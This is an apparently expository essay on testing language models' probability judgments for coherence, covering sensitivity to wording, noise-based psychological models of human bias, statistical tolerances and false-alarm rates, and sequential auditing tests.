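A model's estimates can barely change when a question is repeated and still change a lot when it is reworded. Andrews and Sarkar found this in GPT-OSS-120B. They picked two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025, after the model's release, and asked it the 14 questions about each stock's next-day return five times at a temperature of 1.

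The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging the five answers before computing the guaranteed profit reduced that profit only modestly. Averaging can't increase the guaranteed profit, because any fixed set of bets earns the same against the averaged answers as it earns on average against the separate ones. But averaging can only remove errors that change from one asking to the next.

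The researchers then added short personal notes to the prompts, using the same note for all 14 questions. Most of the seven notes significantly increased the guaranteed profit, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from notes saying that the user felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of "around 70%". A note could increase the profit about tenfold, from 0.0021 to about 0.02, or two percentage points per answer. That is still small, but it would move this model from well inside a 1% tolerance to well outside it.

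An invented example shows how the number 70% could have this effect. If the remark pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70, then 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.61 and 0.43. They now sum to 1.04, and a trader can guarantee a profit of 0.02. The model would give almost the same answers if asked again, so a noise floor based on repetition would be close to zero and the whole violation would look persistent.

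More useful information had mixed effects. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent. Telling the model to count those returns itself and then apply its judgment made the answers much less coherent, and so did adding a news headline. Naming the company also reduced coherence, but by less. Even asking the model in the introduction to consider the next three days instead of two made its forecasts for the first day more coherent.

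Andrews and Sarkar nearly eliminated the incoherence by putting all 14 events in one request. They also tried asking about two events at a time. Pairing an event with its complement reduced the guaranteed profit, while pairing events with a looser logical connection increased it. The benefit of asking questions together therefore seems to come from including related events in the same request. The model can apparently produce coherent numbers for these events when related ones appear together, but it doesn't when asked about each separately.

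### When is sensitivity to wording a fault?

Some changes in wording carry information. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that a user who feels optimistic about a stock may have a reason, so a model that slightly raises the probability of a gain is not clearly wrong. It should then lower the probability of a loss to match. New information can justify changing the probabilities, but they should still be coherent if every question in the check includes that information. If the tester mentions the optimism in only one question, the answers may differ for a good reason.

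Scoring methods can make a model seem more sensitive to rewording than it is. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to scoring methods that failed to recognise correct answers when they were worded unexpectedly.

Other changes have no bearing on the probability, and a model that reacts to them is making a mistake. For example, the payoff from acting on a forecast is not evidence about the event. When Yamin and colleagues added payoffs to a description of the evidence, six small models' probabilities shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond the noise floor when the models answered directly. Training reduced this to between 0.02 and 0.12, so these models need not be that sensitive. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing the same odds in terms of losses instead of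 gains changed models' advice more than repeating a prompt did.

An arbitrary difference between two ordinary phrasings still matters to someone who asks only once. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared five attempts at a question in one wording with five attempts in different wordings. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1 to 10 percentage points and lowered the chance of five correct answers by 0.5 to 11 points. Tests that repeat one prompt therefore overstate how reliable a model will be for people who phrase the question differently.

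The tolerance should apply to the whole violation, including the noise, when someone asks only once. GLM and Gemini are about equally unreliable by that standard. If a system instead averages the estimates from ten wordings, only Gemini would exceed a tolerance of 0.25 in log-odds.

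## Can a noisy but coherent reasoner look biased?

The noise floor that Li and colleagues measured for Jev assumes that random errors push a complement sum up as often as down. But errors in a single answer don't always balance this way. An error can only raise the estimate for an impossible event above 0 or lower the estimate for a certain event below 1. A reasoner whose underlying probabilities are coherent can therefore give answers that break some rules in the same direction every time. Psychologists have used this idea to explain biases in human judgment, and their models predict which checks such a reasoner would pass.

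### Counting from memory with errors

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, describe a reasoner who estimates an event's probability by going through remembered episodes and counting the share in which the event happened. The memories are correct, but the reasoner misreads each one with a small probability d, either seeing the event where it did not happen or missing it where it did. If the true share is P, the average estimate is

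average estimate = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

Suppose the reasoner remembers 100 elections like the one between Alder and Birch, and Alder's side won 60 of them. With d = 0.05, the reasoner recognises 57 of the 60 wins on average and mistakes 2 of the 40 losses for wins, so the estimate for Alder averages 0.59. The estimate for Birch averages 0.41, so both estimates are closer to 0.50 than the remembered frequencies of 0.60 and 0.40.

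Costello and Watts use the story about memory to illustrate the effect of noise from any source. Anything that moves answers towards 0.50 in this way has the same effect on the averages.

Repeating the question does not remove the shift, because the average estimate approaches (1 − 2d)P + d instead of P. A tester who averages out the noise would count the remaining violation as persistent incoherence, even though the reasoner's memories are coherent.

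### Why complements pass and partitions fail

For an event and its negation, the two shifts cancel:

(1 − 2d)P + d + (1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d = 1

With n exclusive cases, one of which must happen, the true probabilities still sum to 1, but each estimate adds its own d:

average sum = (1 − 2d) + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d

With d = 0.05, the estimates sum on average to 1.05 for three candidates, 1.15 for five and 1.40 for ten. Under a tolerance of 0.10, the same reasoner would usually pass with three candidates and fail with five.

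A similar count works for any equation that only adds and subtracts probabilities. With all the terms on one side, the average violation is d × (number of added terms − number of subtracted terms). The addition law, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, has two of each, so it should hold on average. Splitting A into two parts gives P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A), which should average d instead of 0.

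Costello and Watts tested this on students' estimates of Irish weather, such as the chance that a day is "cold and windy". In one experiment, 66 students judged nine pairs of weather events on a scale from 0 to 100. The four combinations with one d term left over averaged between 22.5 and 26.5, so d is about 0.25. In the addition law, where the d terms cancel, the estimates were off by only 3.9 points on average, and by 0.7 in an earlier experiment with 83 people. Individual answers were far from coherent, so this cancellation is good evidence that much of the bias is a common shift.

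Two combinations with two terms left over averaged 48.7 and 52.7, about twice as much. Costello and Watts count this as further support, but each of these combinations is the sum of two of the others, so the doubling follows from arithmetic, however the students made their estimates.

### How often noise reverses a conjunction

The shift alone never makes "A and B" look more probable than A. It preserves the order of the two averages and shrinks the gap between them by a factor of 1 − 2d. But individual estimates vary around their averages, and a smaller gap makes reversals more common. In Costello and Watts's simulations, the reasoner has 100 memories and d is 0.25, which gives each estimate a standard deviation of 0.043. A normal approximation, ignoring ties, then gives these error rates:

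| True gap between P(A) and P(A and B) | Answers in the wrong order |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.10 | 21% |
| 0.20 | 5% |

If "A and B" is exactly as probable as A, a noisy reasoner is equally likely to rate either one higher. The students rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in 46% of cases, and the people in the earlier experiment did so in 49%. A high rate of conjunction errors is therefore poor evidence of faulty reasoning if the tester chose pairs where one event nearly guarantees the other.

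The limit of one half applies when the tester compares the conjunction only with its less probable part. The usual conjunction check uses whichever part received the lower answer, so a low answer for either part can produce an error. If A, B and "A and B" are all equally probable, the answer for the conjunction is the lowest of the three only a third of the time, so the error rate can reach two thirds.

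Averaging repeated answers can make conjunction errors more frequent. When answers are multiples of 10%, a conjunction often gets the same estimate as one of its parts, which doesn't count as an error. Averaging two rounds of answers breaks some of these ties, sometimes leaving the conjunction with the higher estimate, which does count as an error. In Costello and Watts's simulation of an experiment with answers in multiples of 10%, the error rate was 16% for single rounds and 19% for the averages.

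### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, arrive at the same average estimates without any misreading. Their reasoner recalls or imagines N cases, S of which contain the event, and combines this count with a prior assumption about how probable events tend to be. The prior has the same effect as adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't:

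estimate = (S + β)/(N + 2β)

With β = 1, a reasoner who can recall only one election, which Alder's side won, gives Alder 2/3 instead of 1. The average estimate is the same as in the noise model, with

d = β/(N + 2β)

A reasoner with β = 1 who draws 18 cases has a d of 0.05. Zhu and colleagues consider values of β up to 1, for which d cannot exceed 1/3.

In this account, raw frequencies from small samples are too extreme, and moving them towards 0.50 makes them more accurate on average but less coherent. Probabilities that sum to more than 1 across a partition can therefore come from a sensible way of handling limited evidence.

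The Bayesian sampler and the noise model treat conditional probabilities differently. When the noise model estimates how likely frost is on an icy day, it may misread whether a day was icy as well as whether it had frost. The Bayesian sampler considers only icy days and estimates the chance of frost as it would any other probability. Their average estimates differ when the events are strongly linked.

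Zhu and colleagues tested this on 59 people, using "icy" and "frosty" as a rare pair and "normal" and "typical" as a common one. The noise model predicts an average of zero for four combinations of ordinary and conditional probabilities in each pair. Seven of the eight averages differed from zero, in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler also fitted the average answers better for 40 people, compared with 18 for the noise model. In a second experiment with weakly linked events, the sampler was better for 52 of 84 people. The sampler fitted the spread of individual answers better if people draw few cases, but the noise model did as well or better if they draw many.

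Both models can also include more noise for conjunctions, because the reasoner has to check two things in each case. This removes the limits on the rate of conjunction errors, since the average estimate for a conjunction can then be higher than the average for one of its parts. Suppose A has a probability of 0.26 and "A and B" has a probability of 0.25, and d is 0.05 for single events but 0.07 for conjunctions. The average estimates are then 0.284 for A and 0.285 for "A and B".

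### Support theory

An older explanation holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), each description has a level of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

Under this formula, the probabilities of an event and its negation always sum to 1. The probabilities of three or more cases usually sum to more than 1, because a vague description such as "someone else wins" gets less support than the alternatives it covers would get if named separately. Suppose three candidates each have a support of 10, but "someone else wins" has 16 instead of 20. Each candidate's probability is then 10/26, or 0.38, and the three sum to 1.15.

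So far this matches the noise model, but support theory also predicts that naming the alternatives makes them seem more probable. "Either Birch or Cole wins" should get a higher probability than "Alder does not win", even when the two mean the same thing. In the noise model, both descriptions get the same probability on average.

People sometimes fail the complement check, and when they pass, the question format may be part of the reason. Windschitl (2000) argues in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* that asking for a number makes people divide a 100-point scale between the two possibilities, which draws their attention to the alternative. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the two probabilities summed to more than 1 in some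 cases and less than 1 in others.

### Does this noise explain Jev's answers?

Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels sum to 1.14 on average, and Li and colleagues found a sum above 1 for 159 of their 160 items. With three cases, the noise model predicts a sum of 1 + d, so d would have to be 0.14. That value also fixes what Jev's other answers should average:

| Question | Coherent average | Noise model, d = 0.14 | Jev |
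| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The label is X" | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| "The label is either Y or Z" | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.624 |
| "The label is not X" | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.674 |
| "X" plus "either Y or Z" | 1 | 1 | 1.004 |
| "X" plus "not X" | 1 | 1 | 1.054 |

The first row fits automatically because it supplied the value of d. The "either" questions are a real test of the model, and it fits them. It does not fit the "not" questions, whatever the value of d. Noise of this kind can only lower an average of 0.667 towards 0.50, but Jev's average is slightly above 0.667. The mismatch is clearest in the items about premises and hypotheses, where the "not" answers average 0.696. In the medical items they average 0.638, which is at least in the predicted direction.

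Jev's confident answers also don't fit the noise model well. With d = 0.14, the model predicts answers of about 0.14 for an impossible event and about 0.86 for a certain one. Jev's repeated answers differ by only 0.012 on average, so chance would rarely move them far outside that range, yet Jev gives some answers within 0.10 of 0 or 1. The model also predicts zero excess on complement pairs at every level of confidence, but the excess is 0.13 where Jev is least sure of the label and 0.01 where Jev is most sure.

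Support theory does no better. It correctly predicts the excess over three labels, but it also predicts that "either Y or Z" will get a higher probability than "not X", and Jev gives it a lower one.

Qwen3.8-27B does not fit the noise model either. Its first-token probabilities for the three labels sum to 0.71, which would require a negative d. Its written probabilities imply a d of about 0.03 and therefore an average of 0.66 for the "not" questions, but the actual average is 0.71.

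A tester who saw only Jev's three-label sums might have accepted 1.14 as normal for a noisy but coherent model. The "not" questions show that this would be a mistake. Before adjusting a baseline for this kind of noise, a tester should estimate d from one type of question and check whether that value predicts the results on another.

### From four older models to GPT-5

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, were early to look for these patterns in language models. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B" and "B and not A". They combined the answers into eight sums that should all equal zero:

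- two with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, including the addition law
- four with one added term left over, such as P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A)
- two with two added terms left over, such as P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

All four models showed the human pattern, with larger deviations where more terms were left over. The deviations persisted at temperature 0 and grew only slightly at temperature 1, so random token choice caused little of the incoherence. Larger models had deviations closer to zero.

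A model can show this pattern without having coherent probabilities underneath. Zhu and Griffiths point out that answering 0.50 to everything produces the same pattern of deviations. They treat this as the worst case, with deviations of 0.5 where one term is left over and 1 where two are.

They then asked each question five times at a temperature of 1 and compared the variance of the answers with their mean. The variance was highest for means near 0.50 and fell towards both ends, an inverted U that also appears in people's answers. The Bayesian sampler predicts this shape. If M is the mean of repeated answers,

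variance = M(1 − M)/N − β(N + β)/(N(N + 2β)²)

A larger sample lowers the curve, and a stronger prior narrows it. With 18 cases and β = 1, the standard deviation is 0.11 when an event's true probability is 0.50, and 0.05 when its true probability is 0.05. A noise floor measured on confident answers would therefore be too low for uncertain ones.

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results do not distinguish the sampler from the noise model, but they prefer the sampler because it resembles a Bayesian account of how language models learn to predict text. They also suggest that the pattern is inherent in models trained to predict the next word, but results from a newer model make that less likely.

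*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with people who, shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, had judged how likely Biden or Trump was to win particular states, alone and in combination. GPT-5 answered all 78 questions 553 times, each time in the role of one of the human participants, described by age, sex, education and home state.

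| | People | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average miss on complement sums | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average miss on sums of four exclusive outcomes for two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Conjunctions rated above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors that were above both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |

With four exclusive outcomes, the noise model predicts an average sum of 1 + 2d. GPT-5's sums are so close to 1 that d would have to be about 0.0005 or less. The people's sums miss 1 by too much on average for the simple model to explain, since even a d of 0.5, where the answers carry no information, produces an excess of only 1.

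GPT-5's near-perfect sums do not show that it would be equally coherent across separate conversations. Imannezhad and colleagues let it see its last seven questions and answers, to imitate human short-term memory. The six questions about single states came first, so whenever GPT-5 judged the second candidate in a state, it could see its answer for the first and subtract from 100. The questions about combinations were grouped by pair of states, so GPT-5 could probably often see related answers then too.

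This may also explain how GPT-5 could pass both kinds of sum check and still make conjunction errors. The probabilities of the four combined outcomes can sum to 1 but be inconsistent with the answers for single states, which GPT-5 gave earlier and no longer had access to. Imannezhad and colleagues did not test other memory lengths, so this remains a guess. They did rule out that knowing the 2020 result kept the error rate low, because the rate was even lower, at 12.9%, when they asked about unnamed candidates in the 2028 election.

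### Which checks need a different baseline

Noise that moves every answer towards 0.50 affects some checks much more than others. The last column uses the election between Alder and Birch, with d = 0.05, except in the row on exclusive cases, where there is a third candidate.

| Check | Effect on the average | Size with d = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complement | None | 0 |
| Addition law | None | 0 |
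| Total probability, two cases | None in the noise model, small in the sampler | 0 or 0.001 |
| n exclusive cases that cover everything | Sum too high by (n − 2)d | 0.05 |
| An event split in two | Parts too high by d | 0.05 |
| Conditional | Product too low | 0.025 or 0.023 |
| Conjunction, upper limit | Order preserved, gap smaller | Depends on the gap |

The noisy reasoner does well on the total-probability check because it reads every remembered recession as having happened under either Alder or Birch, so the two products add up to the direct estimate. With three cases, it checks each one separately and sometimes counts a recession under two of them or under none. The sum of the products is then too high by a factor of 1 + d, which would turn 0.284 into 0.298.

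In the conditional check, the product P(A) × P(B given A) is always lower on average than the direct answer for "A and B", by between d² and d(1 − d). This holds for both models, provided the noise is the same for every question. A product that is consistently higher therefore needs another explanation.

A complement sum that still differs from 1 after averaging also needs another explanation, such as a tendency to favour "yes", so the complement check is a good test for problems other than this kind of noise.

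## How can a tolerance be set statistically?

To set a tolerance statistically, a tester needs to know how much a coherent model's answers vary and decide how often a false alarm is acceptable. The complement check is the easiest to start with, because a pull towards 0.50 cancels out when the two probabilities are added, leaving only scatter around 1.

### From noise to a tolerance

Suppose a tester has repeated and reworded some questions and found a repeat noise of 0.03 and a wording noise of 0.05 for each answer, both as standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from one answer to the next, the tolerance follows in four steps:

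1. The variances of independent sources add up, so a single answer has a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.05²) = 0.058.
2. A complement sum contains two answers, so its standard deviation is √2 × 0.058 = 0.082.
3. A normal variable falls more than 2.58 standard deviations from its mean 1% of the time. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore needs a tolerance of 2.58 × 0.082 = 0.21.
4. Averaging each answer over three independently chosen wordings divides the standard deviation by √3, which lowers the tolerance to 0.12.

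Asking one wording three times would lower the tolerance only to 0.19, because repetition leaves the wording noise in place.

A tester who has a noise floor instead of a standard deviation can get the same 1% tolerance by multiplying the floor by 3.2. Jev's floor is 0.013, so the tolerance is 0.042. Jev's average miss of 0.064 exceeds this, but the floor covers only variation between repeats of the same question, so the tolerance is too strict for a user whose questions vary in wording.

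The calculation needs both the false-alarm rate and the test's power, which is the chance that a real violation raises a warning. The table shows the power of the example test when each tolerance gives 1% false alarms.

| True violation | One wording (tolerance 0.21) | Three wordings (0.12) | Ten wordings (0.07) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3% | 6% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 32% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 44% | 95% | over 99% |

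With one wording, the test misses more than nine in ten violations of 0.10. To catch 80% of violations of size v, the number of wordings has to be about

(3.42 × 0.082 / v)²

where 3.42 is the 2.58 for the false-alarm rate plus 0.84 for the power. That is 8 wordings for a violation of 0.10 and 32 for a violation of 0.05.

### One answer or a whole model

A tester who runs 500 complement checks at a tolerance of 0.21 should expect five false alarms from a coherent model, and has a 99% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1%, each check can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.002%, which requires a tolerance of 4.26 standard deviations, or 0.35. The correction works even if the checks are correlated, but it reduces the chance of catching a violation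 of 0.20 from 44% to 3%.

Potash used this correction to compare seven models in pairs, a total of 21 comparisons. Grok 4.7 had a larger average violation than Claude Opus 5.5, with a corrected p-value of 0.13. The uncorrected value would have been about 0.006, which would be strong evidence from a single comparison but is weaker as one of 21.

A tester who wants to assess the model rather than any particular answer doesn't need to avoid every false alarm. One option is to keep the tolerance of 0.21 and count the warnings. A coherent model will produce 12 or more warnings in 500 independent checks only about 0.5% of the time.

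Averaging is more sensitive when the errors share a direction. Suppose the sums in the example average 1.02 because the model leans slightly towards "yes". Over 200 independent pairs, the average has a standard error of 0.082/√200 = 0.0058. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tolerance for the average is 0.015, and the test detects the lean 80% of the time. In single checks, the lean only raises the share of warnings from 1.0% to 1.2%.

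One answer and a whole model therefore need different tolerances, here 0.21 and 0.015. Someone about to act on a single pair of answers needs to know whether that pair is unusually incoherent, while the average is enough for choosing between models or checking whether an update has introduced a bias. Li and colleagues measured Jev's average excess on complement sums quite precisely, at 0.054 (95% interval 0.045 to 0.063), although individual pairs varied much more.

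A signed average misses violations in opposite directions because they cancel. To detect them, the tester can average the squared violations and compare the result with the noise variance, here 0.082² = 0.0068. This test is weaker, and over 200 pairs it reaches the same 80% power only when persistent violations have a typical size of about 0.05. It also depends heavily on the noise estimate. If the tester underestimates the standard deviation by 10%, a coherent model will fail nearly half the time.

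### Checks that share an item or a phrase

The calculation for 200 pairs assumes that each pair provides new information. Tests often get several pairs from one item, such as a news report or a medical case, and a model that misreads the item may get all of them wrong in the same way. With m pairs per item and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

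If the 200 pairs come from 50 items with four pairs each, and pairs from the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5. Ignoring it raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. Keeping the rate at 1% requires raising the tolerance from 0.015 to 0.024, which lowers the chance of detecting the lean of 0.02 from 80% to 34%.

A tester who resamples whole items doesn't need to estimate ρ. Li and colleagues drew random sets of items 5,000 times, keeping each item's pairs together, and used the spread of the averages as their interval. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a benchmark for models that return probabilities as Jev does, resampled whole cases for the same reason.

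Resampling cannot correct for a bias caused by a phrase that all the questions share. If the questions in all 200 pairs begin "How likely is it that", and this opening shifts complement sums by 0.02, adding pairs in the same form makes the estimate of that shift more precise but does not remove it.

### Testing against a band of harmless violations

With enough data, any real model will fail a test for exactly zero violation. In the running example, about 20,000 independent pairs would be enough to detect a lean of 0.002 with 80% power, though few users would care about a lean that small.

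A better null hypothesis is that the true violation lies within a band the tester considers harmless. How wide to make it depends on what errors cost, which noise measurements cannot determine. Suppose the tester will accept an average lean of up to 0.02 in either direction. The test should then warn only if the measured lean is too large for a model at the edge of the band, which at a 1% false-alarm rate means

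measured lean > 0.02 + 2.33 × standard error

The multiplier is 2.33 instead of 2.58 because, for a model at the edge, almost all false alarms come from one side.

The tester can clear a model by the same reasoning. If the measured lean is below 0.02 − 2.33 × standard error, the true lean is unlikely to be outside the band. If the measured lean falls between the two limits, the test is inconclusive.

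| Independent pairs | Clear the model | Undecided | Warn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | below 0.006 | 0.006 to 0.034 | above 0.034 |
| 2,000 | below 0.016 | 0.016 to 0.024 | above 0.024 |

With a fixed tolerance, more data makes the result clearer without making the standard stricter. An ordinary significance test has no "undecided" result, so a small study that finds no incoherence can be mistaken for evidence of coherence.

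Allowing a tolerance above zero changes how some of the results from Potash are classified. GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent incoherence, 0.08 in log-odds with an interval from 0.02 to 0.13, counts as a violation in a test against zero. If the harmless band extended to 0.10, about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of one half, the result would be undecided. Claude Haiku 5.5, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.48, would still get a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 had an estimate of 0.00, but its interval reached 0.14, so the study could not show that its incoherence was within the band.

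### Inequalities

The conjunction check needs a one-sided test, because the answer for "A and B" can be far below the answer for A without breaking any rule. Feng therefore gives an inequality a score of zero if it holds and otherwise scores it by the size of the violation.

False alarms are most likely when the conjunction is exactly as probable as A. In the running example, the difference between the two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.082, and 1% of differences exceed 2.33 × 0.082 = 0.19. If the conjunction is really 0.10 less probable than A, a tolerance of 0.19 gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%.

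The full upper limit requires comparisons with both A and B. If all three events are equally probable, a tolerance of 0.19 gives nearly 2% false alarms. Allowing 0.5% false alarms for each comparison keeps the total within 1% and raises the tolerance back to 0.21. The lower limit involves three answers, so it needs a tolerance of about 0.23.

A model can't fail some inequality tests. For three or more events, the lower limit on the probability that all of them occur is the sum of their probabilities minus the number of events, plus 1. On average across the models Feng tested, this limit was zero or below in 84% of the tests, so no answer could violate it. Including such tests raises a model's pass rate without measuring its coherence.

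### Longer sums

When answers are summed, independent noise grows with the square root of the number of answers, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. The table uses the same noise of 0.058 per answer and adds a bias of 0.01 per answer.

| Answers added together | Tolerance for 1% false alarms | Shift caused by the lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
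| 8 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

Longer sums need wider tolerances, but they also make a lean easier to detect, because the total lean rises from a tenth of the tolerance to more than a quarter. Subtracting an answer also adds noise, but it cancels some of the lean. The addition law, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, needs the four-answer tolerance of 0.30 and can't be used to detect a shared lean, because the two subtracted answers cancel it.

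In products, each answer's noise counts in proportion to the number that multiplies it. The total-probability check on the recession in the Alder and Birch election uses five answers, but four of them are multiplied by 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The standard deviation of the gap is

0.058 × √(1 + 0.60² + 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20²) = 0.075

The tolerance is 0.19, slightly less than for a complement check with two answers.

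Feng uses one tolerance, 0.05, for all 50 of the benchmark's rules, whatever the number of answers. This makes the scores easy to understand, but the false-alarm rate varies from rule to rule. Some rules also use only the largest of several gaps. If noise alone pushed a single gap past 0.05 in 8% of tests, the largest of four independent gaps would exceed 0.05 in about 28%.

Repeat noise was small in this benchmark. Feng's team ran some of the models itself, and these gave identical answers to identical requests. Among the five hosted models, the noisiest varied by 0.010 on average. Wording had a much larger effect. On average, the models passed 42% of complement checks when the negation was worded naturally, but only 7% when it followed a fixed template for asking whether a "yes" to the original question would be false. A tolerance based on repeat noise would have been too small to cover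 that difference.

### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues' frequentist metric compares a violation with the spread expected from a forecaster who estimates each probability by running n simulations of the world. If an event's true probability is p, the forecaster's estimate has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. Paleka and colleagues write σ² for 1/n, approximate this noise with a normal distribution, and assume it is independent across events.

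For a complement pair with stated probabilities p and q, the sum should then have a standard deviation of σ√(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)). The test raises a warning if

|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001) > γσ

The left side is the metric, where the 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model is certain. On the right, γ is the number of standard deviations allowed. They set γ to 2.58, for a 1% false-alarm rate, and σ to 0.05, which corresponds to 400 simulations. This gives a cut-off of 0.129, so answers of 0.50 and 0.59, which score 0.128, just pass.

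The tolerance therefore shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It is about 0.09 when both probabilities are near 0.50, 0.04 when they are near 0.95 and 0.05, and 0.02 when they are near 0.99 and 0.01. For a set of exclusive outcomes, the tolerance grows more slowly than the square root of the number of outcomes, because each outcome's probability gets smaller as more are added. With n equally likely outcomes, the variance of the sum is σ²(1 − 1/n), which never exceeds σ².

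Other equations get their own denominators. For the conditional check, let a be P(A), b be P(B given A) and c be the direct answer for both. A small error in a changes the product ab by b times that error, and an error in b changes it by a times that error. Adding the variances gives

|ab − c| / √(ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c) + 0.001)

In the election example with a = 0.60, b = 0.30 and c = 0.24, the score is 0.113. The violation of 0.06 passes.

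If a set of estimates satisfies the required inequality, it passes automatically. If not, the test treats the two sides as if they should be equal. It still uses 2.58, so the false-alarm rate for a single comparison is at most 0.5%. Paleka and colleagues leave a separate one-sided setting to future work.

The 1% false-alarm rate is correct only for the imaginary forecaster. Paleka and colleagues state that σ sets how strict the test is and does not estimate any real forecaster's noise. At a probability of 0.50, their σ implies a standard deviation of 0.025 per answer. The coherent model in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.058, so it would fail about 27% of complement checks at that probability. A tester can fix this by setting σ from the model's measured noise. In the example, a σ of 0.117 matches the noise at 0.50 and brings the tolerance there back to 0.21, while keeping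 it tighter for confident answers. The tighter tolerance helps only if the model's noise also shrinks near 0 and 1, which the tester should check.

### Watching a model over time

The tests so far assume that the tester decides in advance how many checks to run. But someone monitoring a model in use will look at the results as they arrive, and each look is another chance for a false alarm. Testing the running average at the 1% level at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of at least one false alarm to nearly 5%, and further looks raise it more. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) notes that an ordinary p-value requires a sample size chosen beforehand.

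A sequential test avoids this by measuring evidence as a bettor's winnings. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes the general method. The bettor starts with $1, bets against the null hypothesis, and reinvests everything after each round. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds give no expected profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches $1/α is at most α. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, the tester raises a warning when the wealth reaches $100, and can check as often as they like.

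Kotawala applies this to coherence. A model gives K sampled answers to each of m related questions, and the test averages the answers and measures their L2 distance ε from the nearest coherent set. The wealth after a series of such sets is

E = product over all sets of exp(λ(ε² − m/(4K)) − λ²m/(2K))

The positive number λ controls how aggressively the test bets. The allowance m/(4K) is the most that sampling noise could add to ε² on average. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so an average of K independent numbers in that range has a variance of at most 1/(4K), and there are m such averages. The final term compensates for chance fluctuations in the noise around its average. If the model's long-run average answers are coherent, the expected wealth never grows, so Ville's inequality applies. The best λ is not known in advance, so Kotawala splits the initial dollar among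 eight values from 0.05 to 10.

The guarantee is sound under its assumptions, but the allowance makes the test weak. For a complement pair with eight samples per question, the allowance is 2/32 = 0.0625. The squared distance is half the square of the sum's error, so the sum has to be off by 0.35 for the bettor to break even. Even if every sum were off by 0.50, the bettor would need about 590 pairs to reach $100 with the best λ. For complement pairs with K samples per question, the break-even error is 1/√K, so detecting an error of 0.10 requires more than 100 samples per question.

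Kotawala's demonstration seems to show much more power. It uses 603 sets of questions per model, eight samples per question and a threshold of $10,000. Llama 3.3 70B crossed the threshold after 16 sets, GPT-5.4 nano after 177 and GPT-5.4 mini after 422, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never crossed it.

These crossings are hard to reconcile with the formula. About eight in nine of the sets contain only two or three questions. Even if a model's answers were as incoherent as possible, sets that small would need at least 22 rounds to reach $10,000. Llama could therefore have crossed after 16 rounds only if it gave very incoherent answers on at least one of the larger sets.

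Another result in the paper casts doubt on the crossing at 422. Kotawala proves that moving answers to the nearest coherent set reduces their total squared error by at least ε², provided the actual outcomes are coherent, as nearly all of them were. This correction reduced GPT-5.4 mini's squared error by 0.015 per question on the same 603 sets, which implies an average ε² of at most about 0.05. That is below the average allowance of about 0.08, and crossing after 422 sets would require an average ε² of about 0.20. The demonstration may have used a different allowance or different distances. Whatever the reason, the crossing is not good evidence that the test as printed can detect realistic incoherence. Claude's failure to cross is even weaker evidence, since a model whose complement sums were always off by 0.30 would not cross either.

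### Do written probabilities fit the test?

The allowance suits a readout that counts repeated answers, because scoring each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0 gives a variance close to 1/4 when the two are about equally common. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, make a similar assumption by treating each reply as an independent draw. Their sequential test bets on the counts to determine whether a particular answer is a model's most common one.

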